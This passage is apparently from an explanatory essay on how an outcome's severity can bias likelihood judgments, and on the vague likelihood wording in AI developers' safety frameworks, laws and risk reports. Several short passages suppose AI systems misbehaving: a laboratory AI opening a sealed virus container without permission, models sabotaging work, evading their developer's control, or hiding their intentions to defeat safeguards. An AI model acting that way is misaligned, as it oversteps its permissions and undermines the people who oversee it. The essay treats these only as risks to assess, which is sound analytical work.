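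The extra questions might reduce shading, because an expert who is afraid of sounding complacent could report a high Plausibility without raising the probability. But the expert could also exaggerate all three numbers, and a Plausibility of 99.7% would be easy to misreport as near-certain doom. Nobody seems to have tried the method on AI experts, so it is unclear whether they would find the questions easier to answer or just have more numbers to guess.

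### An experiment that would isolate severity

Researchers could measure shading by using the design of Harris and Corner's island experiment, in which only the consequences of the event changed.

Suppose an AI system manages the cold store of a secure laboratory. Experts estimate the probability that the system will open a particular sealed container without permission within the next ten years. Half of them read that the container holds a harmless plant virus, and the other half that it holds an engineered virus that would kill most people on Earth. Neither the AI system nor the laboratory's staff know what is inside, so nobody guards the container more carefully in one version than in the other. An honest expert should give the same estimate in both versions.

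The question has to define the event precisely and state that opening the container counts even if nothing escapes. Experts should estimate the probability of any deaths separately, so that they don't confuse it with the probability that the container opens. Asking every expert to explain the event in their own words would show whether the two groups pictured the same thing.

Because each expert reads a randomly chosen version, both groups should hold the same belief p on average. Under the model, dividing the odds reported for the deadly virus by the odds reported for the harmless one therefore gives the factor by which severity changed w. If typical answers were 5% for the harmless virus and 21% for the deadly one, severity would have raised w about fivefold.

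The sample would have to be fairly large, because experts disagree so much. If the logarithm of their odds has a standard deviation of 2 and their median estimate is 5%, the middle 90% of answers fall between about 0.2% and 59%, which is close to the spread Kauk reports for AI researchers. With that spread, a study would need about 25 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fivefold effect, and about 380 in each group for a 1.5-fold effect.

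Two additions would help explain any difference. The researchers could tell some experts that a regulator will use their answers to decide whether AI systems may run such laboratories, and tell others that the laboratory has already closed its AI programme and wants the estimate only for its records. If Harris is right, severity should raise the estimates only in the first group. The researchers could also publish some experts' answers under their names and keep the rest anonymous. If severity raised the anonymous estimates but not the named ones, fear of seeming alarmist would be a likely reason.

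## What does it imply for risk thresholds in AI safety frameworks?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out when they would add safeguards to a model, delay its release or stop work on it. Many of these decisions depend on a risk threshold, a level of risk above which an activity must stop or change. People who apply a threshold have to judge the likelihood of an outcome they already know to be terrible, so the severity effect could distort their judgment. As in public statements about AI, though, the vagueness of the likelihood terms probably matters much more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to give numerical ranges for these terms in their frameworks.

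### Three ways to set a limit

A developer can set a limit by what a model can do, by a likelihood word, or by numbers for probability and harm. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the rule could take any of these invented forms:

- Add safeguards if the model can guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen.
- Do not release the model unless an attack with its help is very unlikely.
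- Do not release the model if it adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people.

A capability rule gives severity little chance to affect the result, because testers can check what a model can do without estimating how many people want to make a weapon. Someone must still judge likelihood later, when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. A numerical rule limits the risk itself, which is what people care about, but nobody can measure that risk directly. A rule that relies on "very unlikely" is just as hard to check, and two people using it may apply different limits.

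### Numbers for capabilities, words for likelihood

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its thresholds mainly on capabilities and defines some of them quite precisely. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Doubling the pace of AI progress also counts if automation is a plausible cause. According to a footnote, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain.

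Anthropic is much less precise about likelihood. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the model's developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 is tenfold, but it adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Whether that rise counts as significant could depend on which description is used. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

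OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from capabilities. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a danger as relevant only if it meets five criteria, including being plausible and severe. The plausibility criterion sets no minimum probability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the changes, promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still found the resulting standard "super vague" because it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

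The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For several kinds of misuse, a model reaches the level if it would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The framework does not set a probability at which the added harm becomes too large.

### What counts as a catastrophe

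Lawmakers have been more willing to put a number on harm than on probability. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The law does not specify how probable such an incident must be for the risk to count as "material".

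The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to estimating both probability and severity, in numbers or words, and one of the Code's examples pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. Signatories define tiers by capability to decide which risks are acceptable, and may add numerical risk estimates.

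| Framework or law | What counts as the worst harm | Likelihood wording | Numerical range for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | "significantly more likely", "unlikely" | none |
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "plausible", "sufficiently minimize" | none |
| Google DeepMind | severe harm | "heightened risk" | none |
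| EU Code of Practice | large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | the developer chooses | optional |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | "foreseeable and material" | none |

This gap in the laws may have come from developers' frameworks. Those frameworks served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

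An AI incident that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under California law, but it would fall well short of what OpenAI calls severe harm, and even further short of a threat to human existence. Anthropic addresses the legal definition in separate documents. OpenAI addresses it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, and warns that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

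A reader who sees that catastrophic risk is "very low" therefore needs to know which definition of catastrophe the writer used. If every catastrophe under Anthropic's definition also counts under California's, then a catastrophe under California's definition must be at least as probable. The severity effect could lead readers to assume that one under Anthropic's definition is more probable.

### What "very low" means in a risk report

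In February 2026 Anthropic described its new Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The overall ratings are nevertheless in words. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave these:

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
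| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

A reader can't tell whether "very low" alone is meant to be lower than "very low but not negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a phrase similar to the longer one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, calling the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible".

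It can also be unclear which event the rating describes. In the February edition, Anthropic focuses on sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising its probability by half. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such sabotage, and it would raise the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 6%. The possibility of sabotage then adds 1 in 50,000 (two percentage points × 1 in 1,000) to the overall chance of catastrophe. Both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000 might seem "very low", although the first is 50 times the second.

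The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mixes terms for probability with terms for expected harm. It describes a certain kind of misalignment as "very unlikely", which is a probability, and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low", which already takes severity into account. A reader who mistakes "low" for a probability and multiplies it by the number of people who might die counts severity twice, even without any psychological bias.

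Verbal probabilities are just as difficult to combine. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August argument breaks each risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. If "very unlikely" could mean anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, and safeguards fail 30 to 50% of the time, the chance of unprevented harm is between 3 in 10 million and 5 in 100. The upper figure is more than 160,000 times the lower, almost entirely because "very unlikely" covers such a wide range.

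Anthropic may have changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in August out of caution, without raising its central estimate. By thezvi's account, the company's claims about the main pathways still implied a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The August rating therefore already includes a safety margin, so readers who add their own because the outcome is severe are adding a second one.

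thezvi also points out that Anthropic had rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" anyway. A commentator in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described the change as a move up "in severity", although the catastrophe itself was no worse than in February.

Undefined words also make agreement hard to interpret. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic speaker recalls that METR disputed some details of the pilot report but agreed that the risk was very low. METR might have meant 1 in 10,000 and Anthropic 1 in 100. In May 2026 METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating for automated research based on the February edition alone, though later evidence suggested that the model was incapable of such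 research in key fields. If Anthropic had given a number, METR could have explained whether the February evidence allowed for twice that risk or a thousand times as much.

### Counting severity twice

Suppose a regulator compares two hazards with the same probability, one of which would kill 10 people and the other 10,000. The expected number of deaths should differ by a factor of 1,000. An adviser calls both hazards "very unlikely", and the regulator takes this to mean 12% for the smaller one and 20% for the larger one:

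12% × 10 = 1.2 expected deaths

20% × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths

The ratio is now about 1,667, because the regulator has counted severity twice, like the council member deciding on the flood barrier.

An error of this size would change only a few decisions. Imagine that the regulator reviews many activities, each of which could kill 10,000 people. Their probabilities run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, with equal numbers of activities in each tenfold step. The regulator bans any activity with more than one expected death, which means any probability above 1 in 10,000. Raising every probability by two-thirds leads it to ban activities whose true probability lies between 6 and 10 in 100,000. Their share of the total is

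log₁₀(20/12) / 4 ≈ 5.5%,

or about 1 in 18.

Suppose the adviser describes all these activities as "very low" risk and gives no numbers. Their expected deaths range from 0.01 to 100, a 10,000-fold difference. The regulator ought to ban half of the activities but cannot tell which half.

A regulator may reasonably decide that one accident with 10,000 deaths is more than 1,000 times as bad as one with 10 deaths. Dutch planners long used a guideline for hazardous industrial sites that gave large accidents this extra weight. The yearly probability of an accident killing at least N people was not supposed to exceed

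0.001 / N².

An accident that killed 10 people could therefore have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that killed 100 at most 1 in 10 million. Anyone who thought this too strict or too lenient could see the formula and object to it, which they can't do if the extra weight is hidden in how an official interprets "very unlikely". Asking for probability and severity separately helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since the forecasters studied by Liefgreen and colleagues raised the likelihood of severe impacts even on a matrix that recorded severity separately.

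### The case for a number

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability because it states directly how much risk is too much. For example, a company could limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

Aviation regulators have used numerical limits for decades. A system failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance equates with about 1 in a billion per flight hour. The limit is about 1 in 10 million for failures in the next most severe category, "hazardous", and 1 in 100,000 for "major" ones. Each severity level has its own likelihood term and number, so engineers don't have to guess how severity should affect what the term means.

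A company that judges a risk acceptable has in effect set a numerical limit, even if it never publishes one. In the February edition, Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test. In the simplest such test, the benefits must exceed the expected loss. If the benefits were worth 100,000 lives and the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, its probability would have to be below 1 in 80,000, and a risk described as "very low" could be above or below that.

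### The danger of false precision

Critics of numerical thresholds reply that such figures would make guesses about AI look like measurements. The aviation limit began with accident records. Regulators found about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these to aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

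1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion.

The 100 was a convenient assumption, but the accident rate was real. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

Testing can't easily show that the probability of a failure is below a very low limit. To show with 95% confidence that it is below p, a developer needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure. For a limit of 1 in a million, that is about three million trials, and they must closely resemble real use.

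Engineers often reach very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If two independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that an AI model can hide its intentions well enough to defeat both. The chance that both fail is then at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher. Anthropic's August argument has a similar weak point. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if models turned out to have strong covert capabilities.

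Some critics object to using probability at all. Lohn quotes the risk researcher Terje Aven, who says that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and replaced by uncertainty.

These are good reasons to distrust a figure such as 1 in 83,000, but weaker reasons to reject a range such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which allows for a lot of uncertainty and still excludes 1 in 100. If a developer switches from numbers to words, it remains just as uncertain, and readers know less about what it believes. The more serious worry is that a company could adjust its assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit, and that people would trust the result because it was a number.

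### Positions in between

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on those thresholds rather than on numerical risk estimates. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limit. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos and colleagues propose a similar approach for safeguards. A developer turns its risk limit into pairs of measurable indicators, so that if a model scores above a set level on a dangerous task, its safeguards must also score above a set level.

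Under both proposals, people have to interpret likelihood words less often, but someone still has to estimate how much a given capability adds to the risk, and that estimate could be badly wrong.

Lohn would separate evidence from ignorance, and his example of a die shows why a threshold would have to specify which measure it limits. You can see three sides of the die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star (17%), which is Lohn's "Belief", and that as many as four could have one (67%), which is his "Plausibility". A rule against risks above 20% would allow the roll if it limited Belief and forbid it if it limited probability or Plausibility. Limiting Plausibility is the most cautious choice, but when experts know almost nothing about a danger, its Plausibility is close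 to 100%, so the rule would forbid almost everything.

Anthropic's "strong argument" standard is also a compromise, since outsiders can criticise a written argument even if it contains no probability. The standard's main weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that people may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment looks like.

### A reason to choose the lower word

A developer may have a reason to rate a risk low if a high rating means delay. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic promises to delay development if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, give final approval to each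 Risk Report.

We might therefore expect AI developers to feel some pressure to call a likelihood "low", much as a forecaster might stop just short of issuing a disruptive red warning. We infer this from the incentives and from other fields. No study seems to have shown an AI developer choosing a likelihood word for this reason.

The August decisions give some reason to doubt it. Anthropic chose the higher of two defensible ratings, and OpenAI accepted a delay. Developers may also want to appear cautious, because caution earns trust.

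Undefined words would still make understatement hard to detect. If "very low" officially meant less than 1 in 1,000, a developer who privately put the risk at 1 in 100 would have to lie or choose another term. If the term had no definition, the developer could call the risk "very low" without saying anything false.

External review only partly solves the problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Even a reviewer with full access can't tell whether a company chose the right word if the company hasn't defined it.

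A developer can also change the threshold itself. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it said was to match the threat more closely. thezvi worries that the new version covers only models that can replace scarce human experts. thezvi also generally expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Such a change may be sensible, but it makes ratings from different dates harder to compare.

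### Wording rules and their costs

Developers should give a numerical range with a lower limit beside each likelihood word, and divide probabilities below 1% into tenfold steps. For example, "very low" could mean 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The drawback is that developers would have to defend figures based on little evidence, and would probably spend a lot of time arguing about cases near a boundary.

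Reports need separate entries for probability and harm. If a report also rates expected harm, it should give a unit, such as expected deaths per year, because "low" could otherwise describe either the probability or the expected harm. Separate entries make reports longer and require experts to make two difficult estimates instead of one vague rating.

A framework should define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, and give a separate rating for each legal definition that applies. A sharp cut-off will sometimes look arbitrary, as when California's definition treats 50 deaths differently from 51. A death count also can't measure a harm such as the permanent loss of democratic government.

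Any safety margin belongs in the threshold, where people can see it. A developer that considers a 1 in 1,000 risk intolerable might decide to act at 1 in 5,000 and ask its experts for their honest estimates. But people can easily argue for cutting a visible margin when a release is late, and experts who expect managers to ignore it may keep adding their own to their estimates.

When a company changes a risk rating, it should explain whether its estimate moved or its uncertainty grew. Anthropic's August change would have been easier to understand with one range for February and another for August. Journalists may still report only the upper end of the new range, which would make a company that admits uncertainty look more dangerous than one that hides it.

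Finally, the estimate should come from people who have nothing to lose from a delay, preferably before they learn which figure would trigger one. This should reduce the temptation to choose a figure just below the threshold. However, outsiders know less about the model than its developers do, and need time and access to catch up. It would also be hard to keep the threshold from them, because it has to be public for anyone to hold the developer to it.
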